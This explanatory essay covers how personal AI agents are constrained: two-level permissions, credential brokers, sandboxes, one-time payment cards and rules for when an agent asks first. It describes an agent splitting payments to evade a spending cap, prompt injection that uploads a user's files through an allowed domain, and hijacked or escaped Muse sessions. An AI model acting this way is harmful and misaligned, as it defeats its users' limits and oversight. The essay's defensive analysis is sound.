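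None of these mechanisms preserves the reason for a request. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They warn that small misunderstandings can spread through a long chain of agents because each one passes on the request as "an unthinking router". For example, a user may ask for a flight that arrives in time for a funeral, and the agent may ask its helper for a flight under $400. The helper rightly has less authority than the agent, but it doesn't know about the funeral, so it may choose a flight that arrives too late. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or refer it to a person, which is harder at night, when the user may be asleep.

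### A standing permission with a short-lived one inside it

An agent that works every night can't ask its user to sign a new contract each time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system with two levels of permission for such work. The user sets up a long-lived standing permission. At the start of each work cycle, a separate service uses it to issue a short-lived permission for that cycle alone.

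The agent works with the short-lived permission. If the user lowers a spending cap on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's permission contains the new cap. If the user withdraws the standing permission, the service stops issuing short-lived ones. A stolen short-lived permission works only until the cycle ends. How long each permission should last is a separate choice, but an eight-hour cycle loses much of the benefit.

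### A cancelled flight

Suppose a traveller has a flight from Denver to Boston at ten tomorrow morning, and a storm is coming. Before going to bed, she lets her agent rebook the flight if the airline cancels it, for up to $400. A full version of that permission might look like this:

| Field | What she grants | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The airline's own booking record lists the flight as cancelled | Anyone can send an email announcing a cancellation |
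| Account | Her existing account with the airline, and one payment card | The agent can't use her other cards or her employer's travel account |
| Operation | Search for flights and book one seat | Software refuses anything not on the list |
| Recipient | The airline only | Her passport details and payment go nowhere else |
| Amount | $400 in total, including taxes and fees, across all attempts | Two bookings of $300 would break the limit |
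| Duration | From 11 pm until 7 am | She can decide for herself once she is awake |
| Purpose | Same passenger, Denver to Boston, arriving by 6 pm tomorrow | Software can check these facts, though not her reason for travelling |
| Helpers | One, which may only search | The helper can't book or pay |

Some of these fields protect the traveller from problems that "rebook my flight for up to $400" would miss. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can properly influence an agent's decision without authorising it. An email about a cancellation is a good reason to check the booking record, but only the record should activate the permission. They also warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the airline's website crashes during payment and the agent tries again, the traveller could end up with two seats. The limits of one seat and $400 in total help only if the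 software counts the first payment as spent until it confirms that the payment failed.

Suppose the airline cancels the user's flight at 2 am. The agent finds a non-stop flight for $390 and a $260 flight with a 35-minute connection in Chicago. Both arrive before 6 pm and satisfy every field of her permission. An agent that tries to save money books the cheaper flight, which she would never have chosen because she could miss the connection and spend the night in Chicago.

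Now suppose the only seat left costs $410. The software must refuse the purchase because of her $400 cap, although she would probably be happy to pay the extra $10. An overeager agent might try to get around the cap, for instance by paying a $390 fare and then a $20 seat fee as a separate transaction. Each payment would pass a limit of $400 per transaction, but together they would exceed a $400 limit on the total. She can raise the cap if the agent can reach her, but otherwise she loses the seat.

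In the last case, the airline offers to refund her original ticket through a partner company, where she would need a new account. This costs nothing, so a check on the amount alone would allow it. But opening an account isn't on her list of permitted operations, and the partner isn't an approved recipient. The agent would also have to accept terms on her behalf and share her personal details, and taking the refund might end her right to a free seat on a later flight. The software should block the transaction, and the agent should tell her about the offer in the morning.

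### Authorised but wrong

The Chicago flight shows the main limit of any permission. It states what the agent may do, and the user wants only some of those things. Kaul and colleagues express the problem as a condition on a proposed action α:

R(α) = Valid and α ∉ I.

R is the service's check that an action falls within the agent's permission, and I is the set of actions the owner intends. An action that passes the check but lies outside I is authorised but still wrong. In their example, an agent may issue refunds up to a certain sum. A refund below that sum passes every access check, even if the business would have wanted a manager to look at it first or had suspended refunds that week. The $410 seat is the reverse case, because the owner intends the action but the service correctly rejects it.

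AgentBound tries to narrow the gap by consulting three sources before each action: the permission itself, the owner's "behavioral constitution" (a signed set of rules about how the agent should use its permissions), and the website's description of what the action does, how risky it is and whether it can be reversed. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one applies. If the traveller had a rule that she must review any connection under an hour, and the airline's description led to a "permit" verdict for an ordinary booking, the results would be as follows.

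| Proposed action | Permission | Her own rules | Airline's description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop flight, $390 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 35-minute connection, $260 | Permit | Review | Permit | Review |
| Non-stop flight, $410 | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Refund through a new account | Deny | Permit | Review | Deny |

Kaul and colleagues specify that passing a review never enlarges the underlying permission, so the traveller would have to change the cap itself to book the $410 seat. Zhou and Zhang define approval more loosely, to include confirmations that expand the grant. The stricter design seems better for unattended work because it prevents a hurried tap on "Approve" from changing a spending limit that the user set with more care. An app can still make the change easy by offering to raise the cap to $410 for this booking only.

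The constitution helps only with wishes that somebody has written down. The traveller could add a rule about connections, and the agent could still book a flight from an airport two hours away or a seat that separates her from her child. AgentBound can compare an action with her rules, but it has no access to I. Kaul and colleagues also exclude prompt injection and failures of the model's alignment from the system's scope, so AgentBound cannot replace a model that understands what people usually want from a flight.

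Turning every preference into a strict rule also causes problems, because there may be no option that satisfies every rule. On the night of a storm, an agent that must find an aisle seat on a non-stop flight from the nearest airport will probably find nothing. Strict rules suit outcomes the user would refuse in any circumstances. The agent can weigh the other preferences against one another, as a human assistant would, though the user has to accept that it will sometimes choose badly.

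### From plain wishes to enforceable rules

Most people will type a sentence rather than fill in a table with eight fields, and a model can turn that sentence into rules that ordinary software enforces. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do part of this. GuardAgent writes checking code. Conseca derives a policy for each task from sources that its designers trust, so a stranger's email can't influence the rules. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's plan. If any of these systems translates its input incorrectly, the software will enforce the wrong limits.

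Language models show promise at translating instructions into rules, but the rules can miss dangerous actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested safety rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of all hazardous actions. o1 dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

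This pattern is a reason to write permissions as lists of what the agent may do. If the model leaves an action off such a list, the agent can't take it and the user is inconvenienced, but the agent can still take an action left off a list of prohibitions. The flight permission mostly avoids this danger because it allows only the operations it lists. The missing rule about connections is an exception because it would have prohibited something within an operation she had allowed.

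Software can also predict what a user would decide. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people which data they would let an agent share and trained a model to predict their answers. The model was right about 85% of the time overall, about 94% of the time when its confidence was high, and only about 67% of the time when it had none of the person's earlier decisions. A 15% error rate may be tolerable for suggesting a setting that the user then confirms, but it is far too high for deciding alone, since an agent that made ten such decisions a night would get one or two wrong.

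Sceptics say fine-grained settings are pointless because people ignore them, and research on phones partly supports this. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. In its online survey, just 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. However, the screens appeared before people had used the app, when they had little reason to care, and Android later switched to asking when an app first needs a permission. The study is therefore better evidence against long lists at setup than against detailed permissions in general.

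An agent's developer can also fill in most of the details. In the flight example, the existing booking supplies the route, passenger and airline, and sensible defaults would cover the operations, the helper and the ban on new accounts. The traveller needs to supply only the price and the latest arrival time. The app could then show her the finished permission in two lines and ask whether she would accept a tight connection to save money, which the agent can predict will matter.

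## How do an isolated computer and hidden credentials limit the damage?

A permission limits an agent only if the agent can't get around whatever enforces it. For example, an agent with the password to a mailbox could sign in directly and bypass a read-only setting in its own app. Developers therefore put the agent on an isolated computer and keep passwords and tokens where it can't read them.

### Limits and tendencies

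A user can tell an agent never to reveal a password, and a developer can train the model to follow such instructions. Both make a leak less likely, but Anthropic writes that such defences shape "only what the agent tends to do", because a model's behaviour always involves some chance. If the password never reaches the agent's computer, the agent can't reveal it, even if a careless user, a hostile email or the model's own overeager plan calls for it.

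Anthropic uses isolation mainly to cap the damage an agent can do. Suppose an agent misuses a payment card once in every 1,000 purchases. If the card has a $10,000 limit, the agent could waste up to $10,000. A better model might misuse the card only once in 10,000 purchases, but it could still waste $10,000. A single-use card with a $40 limit caps the loss on that purchase at $40, even with the weaker model.

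Isolation limits the damage only if nothing the agent can influence can turn it off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so persuasive hostile text or a tired user's click could let a command run unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. Anthropic chose the stricter design because most Cowork users can't judge technical commands, while programmers often can.

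In the strict version, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and it couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside the virtual machine and left the code that the agent executes inside. Anthropic says this weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

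Firm limits also reduce interruptions. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let the agent read files but write only to the project folder, and that blocked network access by default. Permission requests then fell by 84%. This reduction is even more useful for an agent that works at night, when nobody is there to answer requests.

### One login

Muse has a credential broker, a component that holds credentials and uses them for the agent without showing them to it. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes each user's virtual machine as "two isolated security domains on one box". One domain, which Meta calls the runtime cell, contains the agent, its tools and the user's working files. A process with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary account's rights outside it. The credentials are in a separate store outside the cell, on the same virtual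 machine.

Suppose a user asks Muse about tomorrow's appointments:

1. The user has already connected a calendar, and Muse's software put the calendar service's token in the store outside the cell.
2. The agent writes a request for tomorrow's events. The request doesn't contain the real token.
3. The request reaches Sentinel, the action reviewer, which decides whether it may go out. As Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Sentinel swaps in the real token at the network boundary.
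4. The calendar service receives an ordinary request with a valid token and returns the appointments.
5. The agent reads the appointments and answers the user.

If a hostile email later causes the agent to send a stranger all the information it holds, one day's appointments may leak but the token won't. A stranger with the token would have access to the whole calendar until somebody cancelled the token.

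Passwords for ordinary websites are harder to hide completely. Meta says that a password the user types into Muse's browser also goes into secure storage, and at launch it planned to let Muse use logins from the password manager 1Password. After login, though, the browser holds a cookie that usually opens the account without the password. A broker therefore has to keep cookies away from the agent too.

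Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the keychain, the operating system's protected password store, and gives the virtual machine a token that lasts for one session. An attacker could steal this token, but it has fewer permissions than the user's login, and Anthropic can cancel it without signing the user out.

### The token that controls the agent

Neither design protects the credential that lets the user give orders to the agent. On 21 September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier. According to Columbus, malicious software already running on the user's Mac could capture the token that controls the agent, without special permission from the operating system. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

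Meta fixed the app within a day. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the flaw was a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit, meaning that an attacker already needed software running on the Mac. Wardle confirmed that the fix worked but pointed out that a scammer could trick a user into running that software. Singleton's description is accurate, but scammers regularly do this, so the requirement is limited reassurance.

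The flaw left Muse's cloud credential store intact, but an attacker wouldn't have needed to break into it. Someone who controls the agent can ask it to read the calendar, and the broker will supply the calendar token as usual. Connecting more accounts to an agent makes the token that controls it more valuable, so users and developers should protect that token at least as well as the most sensitive account behind it.

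### One purchase

For payments, a broker can replace the real card number with one that is nearly worthless to a thief. Muse pays through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains how an agent's developer uses the wallet, and one of its examples is a purchase of running shoes for $120 plus $11 shipping.

1. The agent works out how the shop takes payment. It then sends Link a spend request for $131 that names the shop and describes the purchase in at least 100 characters.
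2. Link shows the request to the user, who has 30 minutes to approve it.
3. After the approval, Link issues a card number that works once.
4. The agent's software enters this number and the billing address in the shop's payment form.
5. The shop charges the one-time card, and Link takes the money from the user's real card or bank account.

The shop and the agent never receive the real card number. If thieves later break into the shop's records, they find a number that no longer works. The agent still learns the user's name and address, which the shop needs for delivery and a one-time card does not hide.

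Stripe also tries to keep the one-time number out of the text the model reads. It tells developers of hosted agents to send the number straight to a protected file, because anything in the agent's ordinary output can end up in transcripts and logs. The output then shows only the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date.

The agent also can't spend more than the user approved. Some shops show the shipping cost only after the customer enters a card. If the user had approved $120 and the total rose to $131, the agent would have to ask again. A one-time card can't be charged twice, so a retry after a crash would need a second approval to charge the user again.

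One-time cards still rely on the agent's software to supply the shop's name and web address, as well as the description that the user reads before approving. A deceived agent could describe a fraudulent shop as reputable. Link avoids part of this problem with two other kinds of payment credential because Link itself identifies the seller for those.

Muse uses a version of this system. Stripe says Muse can use a payment method saved in Link at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and gets a single-use card for purchases elsewhere. In both cases, the user approves the total in the chat.

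Dots have had something similar since November. OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), introduce ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the checkout a substitute payment credential and hides the real card from the agent and the business. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI is gradually releasing Wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. It warns that an approval doesn't confirm an order, so the user should look for the merchant's confirmation.

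These systems suit an agent whose user is awake. The traveller who let her agent rebook a cancelled flight overnight would lose the $390 seat if the agent could pay only through Link, because its 2:00 am request would expire at 2:30 while she slept.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Case | What the agent can use | What stays hidden, and where | What the outside service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
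| Muse reads a calendar | The appointments | The calendar token, in a store outside the agent's cell | An ordinary request with a valid token |
| Claude Cowork works for one session | A limited token for that session | The user's own credentials, in the computer's keychain | The session token |
| An agent pays with a one-time Link card | The one-time number, and the user's name and address | The real card or bank number, at Link | The one-time number, and the user's name and address |
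| A dot pays with ChatGPT Wallet | A substitute credential, at the checkout | The real card number, in Wallet | The substitute credential |

### Files

An agent can damage files without any credential if its software can reach them. In Claude Cowork, the user picks a folder and the virtual machine connects to it, along with a folder of Claude's own settings. The agent can't see the rest of the computer's files. Anthropic offers three levels of access to a folder:

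- **Read-only** suits reference material. The agent can summarise ten years of tax returns but can't alter them.
- **Read-write** lets the agent create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write without deletion** suits jobs like adding receipts to an archive, where the agent has no reason to remove anything.

The last of these protects less than its name may suggest, because an agent that can edit a contract may be able to erase all its text without deleting the file. Backups or saved earlier versions would make the text recoverable.

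A permitted folder can contain a shortcut to a file somewhere else on the computer. If the software that controls access approves the shortcut because it is inside the folder, the agent can use it to reach that file. Anthropic therefore says the software must work out where a shortcut leads before deciding whether to allow access.

### The approved destination

Network limits control where an agent can send what it has read. The strictest setting blocks every connection, but an agent can't book travel without one. A common compromise is to allow connections only to approved destinations. NVIDIA (2026) describes its OpenShell sandbox as blocking outgoing connections by default and keeping real keys outside the sandbox.

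Such lists are hard to write well. OpenAI points out that many legitimate websites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link that starts at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. Even loading a page can leak information, because a web address can carry data. But a very short list produces frequent warnings, which cause approval fatigue.

An outside researcher found a subtler weakness in Claude Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so that service was on its list of approved destinations. The service also lets customers upload files. A malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

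Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places Claude could talk to, but it now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach there. The entry for Anthropic itself was meant to let Cowork use the model, but it also allowed uploads to anyone's account.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that only lets through requests to Anthropic's service if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. An upload to an attacker's account therefore fails. The checkpoint has to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's software.

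Anthropic could make this repair because it runs both the agent and the service. The maker of a personal agent would need a comparable check for every mail provider, file store and shop its users connect. Approving a file-storage service so that an agent can save documents there may also let the agent share them with strangers, unless the token or another check prevents this.

*I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) shows how much data can leave through a single approved connection. James asked Muse to archive the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. The archive unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes and held Muse's internal documentation, memory files, activity logs and some SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. James was entitled to ask for his own agent's files, and the archive appeared to contain the part of the machine where Muse is designed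 to work. But the same files would be valuable to an outsider, and an agent with this access can gather them in response to one request. The files on an isolated computer can therefore still be harmful in the wrong hands, even if account passwords are kept off it.

### What a perfect sandbox can't prevent

An agent that is logged in to an email account can misuse it without breaking any of these limits. Suppose it sends a confidential salary list to a whole department. The mail service is an approved destination, the broker supplies a valid token, and the agent has permission to send. The sandbox can't distinguish this message from the one the user wanted. Narrower permissions, such as limits on recipients, can help, and so can a reviewer that judges the content of each action.

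The misuse may not be obvious from the logs either. Anthropic says that when hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only "a successful, authorized API call", meaning a normal request to a service. It therefore recommends checking tool outputs before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

Isolation can also hide the agent from security teams. Companies commonly install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the security software out, so the software could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

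An employer may not know that Muse has access to company systems. Columbus notes that an employee can connect work email or give Muse a key to a business service. Many companies look for outside software by checking which apps have received access through OAuth, but a key that an employee hands over doesn't appear in that list. Muse gives the user a record of its actions, but Columbus found no equivalent for a security team.

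The limits themselves can contain mistakes, as the reports on Muse show:

- Meta repaired a flaw just before the September launch that could have let a user get out of their virtual machine and into sensitive internal Meta databases, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*.
- An outside researcher reported another that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. The account is in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).
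- In November, researchers described a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

These flaws show that a limit outside the model restricts what can happen only if its code is correct. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation tools in its products held up, while the parts it had written itself were more likely to fail, including the filter that let the files out. Still, a developer who finds such a bug can usually fix it for everyone and test the fix, whereas retraining a model to resist one trick doesn't give the same assurance that it will resist the next one.

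Meta pays outsiders to look for these problems. Sheasha reports a top reward of $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

### At home or on a company's servers

Someone who runs an agent at home controls the hardware but also has to set up the protection. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a central program, the Gateway, that holds the agent's credentials and connections. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, but the sandbox for the agent's work is off, so the agent's commands run directly on the machine. Summer Yue ran OpenClaw on her own Mac mini, which let her kill the agent's processes by hand but did not protect her mail.

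Running a home agent on a dedicated computer with few files limits what it can damage, but doesn't necessarily keep the user's data at home. If the agent uses a model on a company's servers, the software has to send that company the text the model reads, which may include private emails.

Home users can get some protections from companies. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill* connects Hermes, an agent that people can run themselves, to the same Link wallet that Muse uses. The user approves each purchase in Link's app or website, and Hermes can't approve one itself. The real card number stays with Link even if somebody takes over the home computer.

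Muse's users get isolation without configuring anything, but they have to trust Meta. Its policies forbid staff from looking inside users' virtual machines, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Singleton acknowledged to Wired that the company could technically do so. The isolation was not designed to keep out the company that owns the hardware. In normal use, Muse also sends text from the virtual machine to the model and technical measurements to Meta. Axios reports that Meta can use queries to its models by default, though users can turn this off.

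A hosted agent can also have access to the user's own computer, which makes the choice less clear-cut. Muse's Mac app can read local files, messages, notes and calendars if the user allows it, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. Someone who installs it has to consider both Meta's access to the cloud machine and what malicious software on the Mac might do with the app.

In September 2026, Meta announced Muse Confidential VM, a version in which it promises to give up its own access to the user's virtual machine. Meta says it will encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. It plans to release this version by the end of the year.

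The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that is meant to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software it loads. The user's device can check the fingerprint and withhold the key if someone has changed the software.

Meta has used this technology before, in a WhatsApp feature that summarises private messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that undermined its privacy, all of which Meta then patched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that anything the hardware fails to measure, and any missing check, can give an attacker a way in. For example, if the fingerprint leaves out a settings file, someone at Meta could change that file without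 the user's device detecting it.

The audit is a reason to have Confidential VM tested independently before relying on it for medical or financial records. The testers would also need to examine how Muse sends text to its model, since encrypting the virtual machine protects a conversation only while it is inside that machine.

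## When should an agent stop and ask?

The traveller's agent could book her a seat with a 35-minute connection because her permission allowed it and nobody had asked her about connections. A question would have prevented that, but when an agent asks about every action, its user soon starts approving all of them. Developers need a confirmation threshold that separates useful questions from the rest.

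### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent is about to do something that its permission allows. Let p be the chance that the user wouldn't want the action, and let L be the loss if the agent takes it anyway. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L.

If the agent asks first, the user catches a wrong action with probability q. Asking also has a cost, c, which covers the user's time, the interruption and any harm from the delay. The expected loss is now p × (1 − q) × L + c. This is smaller than p × L when

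p × q × L > c.

Suppose an agent is about to make a non-refundable $500 booking, and it gets 2% of such bookings wrong. If the user catches half of these errors when asked, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5. If the interruption costs the user 50 cents, the agent should ask. But if the user is tired of requests and catches only 5% of errors, asking prevents an expected loss of only 50 cents, which equals the cost of the interruption.

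When archiving a newsletter, the agent might be wrong more often, say 5% of the time, but the user can find an archived message in a few seconds, so a mistake costs perhaps 10 cents. Even with an attentive user, asking prevents an expected loss of only a quarter of a cent. The agent should archive the newsletter and mention it later.

Rearranging the rule gives the smallest loss worth asking about, c / (p × q). With a 2% error rate, this is $50 for an attentive user and $500 for the tired user.

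The formula ignores the chance that a user will reject a good action by mistake, which makes asking less valuable. A more serious problem is that nobody knows p exactly. The agent's own estimate is least reliable when it matters most, because an agent misled by a hostile email may be quite sure it is right. For a $10,000 transfer, asking is worthwhile even if the chance of error is only just above one in 10,000, and no agent can estimate its own errors that precisely. A fixed rule that such transfers always need approval is therefore better than a calculation.

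Delay can also cost much more than 50 cents, for instance when the last good seat will be gone before the traveller wakes.

### An older version of the same problem

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research examined when a program should act on its own and when it should ask first. His example was LookOut, which read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The comparison gives two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

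LookOut was also designed to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading the message, since an interruption is more disruptive at some moments than at others. An always-on agent can similarly save questions that aren't urgent for a time when its user normally deals with messages.

Horvitz's analysis had no separate term for a user who says yes without reading. This mattered less for LookOut, which made its offer while the user had the relevant email open. A personal agent may send a question about a booking to someone who is in a supermarket queue and hasn't thought about it for days. When the agent calculates whether to ask, it has to include the chance that the user will catch an error.

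### Why extra requests weaken the important ones

Suppose the agent makes the $500 booking and archives 40 newsletters on the same day. The table compares asking only about the booking with asking about all 41 actions, assuming that 41 requests reduce the user's chance of catching an error from 50% to 5%.

| | Asks about the booking only | Asks about all 41 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented on the booking | $5.00 | $0.50 |
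| Expected loss prevented on the newsletters | None | $0.01 |
| Cost of asking, at 50 cents a request | $0.50 | $20.50 |
| Net value | $4.50 | −$19.99 |

Most of the difference is the user's time, and 50 cents may be too much for a quick tap. But the newsletter requests would do harm even if they took no time, because they reduce the booking's protection by $4.50. That is a loss of about 11 cents per newsletter request, while each could save only a quarter of a cent. A developer who judges each request separately will miss this loss because it falls on the booking.

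An agent handling 40 newsletters could ask about them all in a single request that lists the senders. This saves the user time and attention, but makes them less likely to notice one wrong item. Batching therefore suits similar actions that are easy to undo. The agent should ask about a $500 booking separately.

Experiments with computer warnings confirm that people's attention falls with repetition, though how quickly depends on the person and the requests. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. Attention to repeated warnings declined, but partly recovered between one day and the next. In the paper's three-week field experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the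 warnings' appearance kept changing.

People may approve a request just because it looks familiar. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People agreed more often when it resembled a software licence agreement, which almost everyone accepts without reading. An agent's request to spend $500 should therefore look different from its request to archive a newsletter. The experiment didn't involve AI agents, whose requests vary more than an app's warnings do, so the size of the effect may differ.

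### Do people read what they approve?

The best-known figure on approval fatigue in agents is that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's claim that fatigue appeared within weeks of launch is plausible, but this figure doesn't prove it.

Even a perfectly careful user approves most requests if most of them are fine. If 2% of an agent's requests are mistakes, a user who catches every mistake approves 98% of requests, and a user who catches only 5% of mistakes approves 99.9%. Their approval rates are almost the same, although the first user catches 20 times as many mistakes. Users who refuse 7% of requests could be careful people whose agent is wrong 7% of the time, or careless people whose agent is wrong far more often. Some users will also refuse a good action because they have changed their minds.

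A developer can measure users' attention by planting errors, such as a booking for the wrong date, in a test where nothing real is at stake and counting how many the participants reject. Comparing the first ten requests with the last ten would show how much their attention had declined.

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84% without asking users to be more careful. The remaining requests mostly concern actions that would go beyond the sandbox's limits, so they are more likely to deserve attention. In terms of the rule, the sandbox reduces L for actions inside it until asking is no longer worthwhile. However, Anthropic's figure doesn't measure whether users catch more errors among the remaining requests.

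Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. The study also found that on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

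Experienced users may have found a better method, but people who had a bad experience with automatic approval may also have stopped using the tool, which would leave the satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic itself calls the approach fallible, because it depends on someone technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. That person also has to be there, so if an agent works at 3 am, the actions it should hold back have to be set in advance.

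People are also not very good at setting such rules in advance. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people about sharing data with an agent. The participants often allowed too much or too little, and fewer were willing to let the agent apply their choices automatically when they had made mistakes. But their preferences were fairly consistent within one kind of situation. An agent that has asked once whether it may give a hotel its user's phone number probably doesn't need to ask again for the next hotel. It should still ask before giving a hotel the user's passport number.

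### Defaults for sending, buying, deleting and sharing

Most users will never calculate p × q × L, so the product's defaults largely determine when the agent asks them. Muse and dots both do low-risk work without asking and ask about the rest, but they separate the two in different ways.

Axios reports that Meta's general rule for Muse is that the agent needs approval for more sensitive actions but can go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. For dots, the need for approval depends largely on which of ChatGPT's four approval levels the user has chosen for each connected app. Payments, bookings and money transfers on websites have separate rules.

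The table includes OpenAI's 2025 agent for comparison because the company published test results for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to ask before finalising any action that affects the outside world.

| Action | Muse | Dots | ChatGPT agent (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | Needs approval for an email | Depends on the level chosen for the app | Asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages |
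| Buying | Needs approval of the total | Asks before a payment or booking; the user makes any money transfer | Asked before 100% of financial transactions |
| Deleting | Covered by the general rule on sensitive actions | Depends on the level chosen for the app | Covered by the general training to ask |
| Sharing | Covered by the general rule on sensitive actions | Depends on the level chosen for the app | Asked before 100% of changes to permissions, for example on a shared document |

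Deleting and sharing need more precise defaults than these, because some deletions are easy to undo but sharing a document is not. A sensible default would let an agent move one message to the bin without asking, but require approval before it permanently deletes anything, deletes in bulk or gives anyone new access to a file.

A user can test whether their agent asks before acting by giving it a harmless task, such as sharing an empty document with a second address they own. Users of dots are better off checking each app's permission level first, because only the two strictest levels guarantee that the dot will ask before deleting or sharing a file.

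Dots can also ask before they open each new website. Xcelcor advises users to keep this setting on "Always ask", and OpenAI doesn't recommend "Always allow". Asking every time is reasonable for a user's first few tasks. But a dot that compares hotel prices might open a dozen unfamiliar sites in one evening, and few people can judge from an address whether a page contains hostile instructions. The user would catch few problems, and the requests would use up attention the user will need for the booking.

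### How reliably does an agent ask?

A default helps only if the agent follows it. OpenAI's 2025 agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time across all relevant actions. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The table shows much better results for critical actions.

These scores penalize missed questions but not unnecessary ones. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the questions. A fuller test would also report how many of the agent's questions concerned actions that didn't need approval.

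The user's attention matters more than the agent's reliability in this illustrative example. If the agent asks about the $500 booking 91% of the time and the user catches half of the errors, the questions prevent an expected loss of $4.55. If the agent always asks but the user catches only 5% of the errors, the questions prevent an expected loss of $0.50.

Even rare lapses matter, though, when the possible loss is very large. OpenAI also trained the 2025 agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, but in testing it refused only 89% of them, compared with 98% for an older OpenAI agent. Software that blocks a transfer until the user approves it doesn't rely on the model's judgement or on its memory, which seems to have failed in Summer Yue's case.

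### What a usable request contains

In a request, the agent should tell the user exactly what it will do, why, what effect this will have and whether anyone can undo it. The table uses made-up details to compare a poor request with a better one from the dot that noticed a forgotten invoice.

| Part | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Use email? | Send invoice 27, for $600, to the publication's accounts address |
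| Effect | Missing | The publication will be asked to pay within 30 days |
| Reason | To finish your task | Your article appeared on 3 September, and your sent mail contains no invoice for it |
| Undo | Missing | You can send a correction, but you can't recall this email |
| Missing information | Missing | No written agreement on the fee was found; $600 is what you charged last time |

The last row gives the user the best chance of catching an error. The tester knows whether the publication agreed to pay $600, but the agent has only guessed. Without that row, he would have to notice that the figure was a guess. Bartak (2026), in *What Your AI Approval Button Hides*, likewise says a request should show any missing fact the decision depends on, along with the exact reply, the recipient, the consequence and the evidence.

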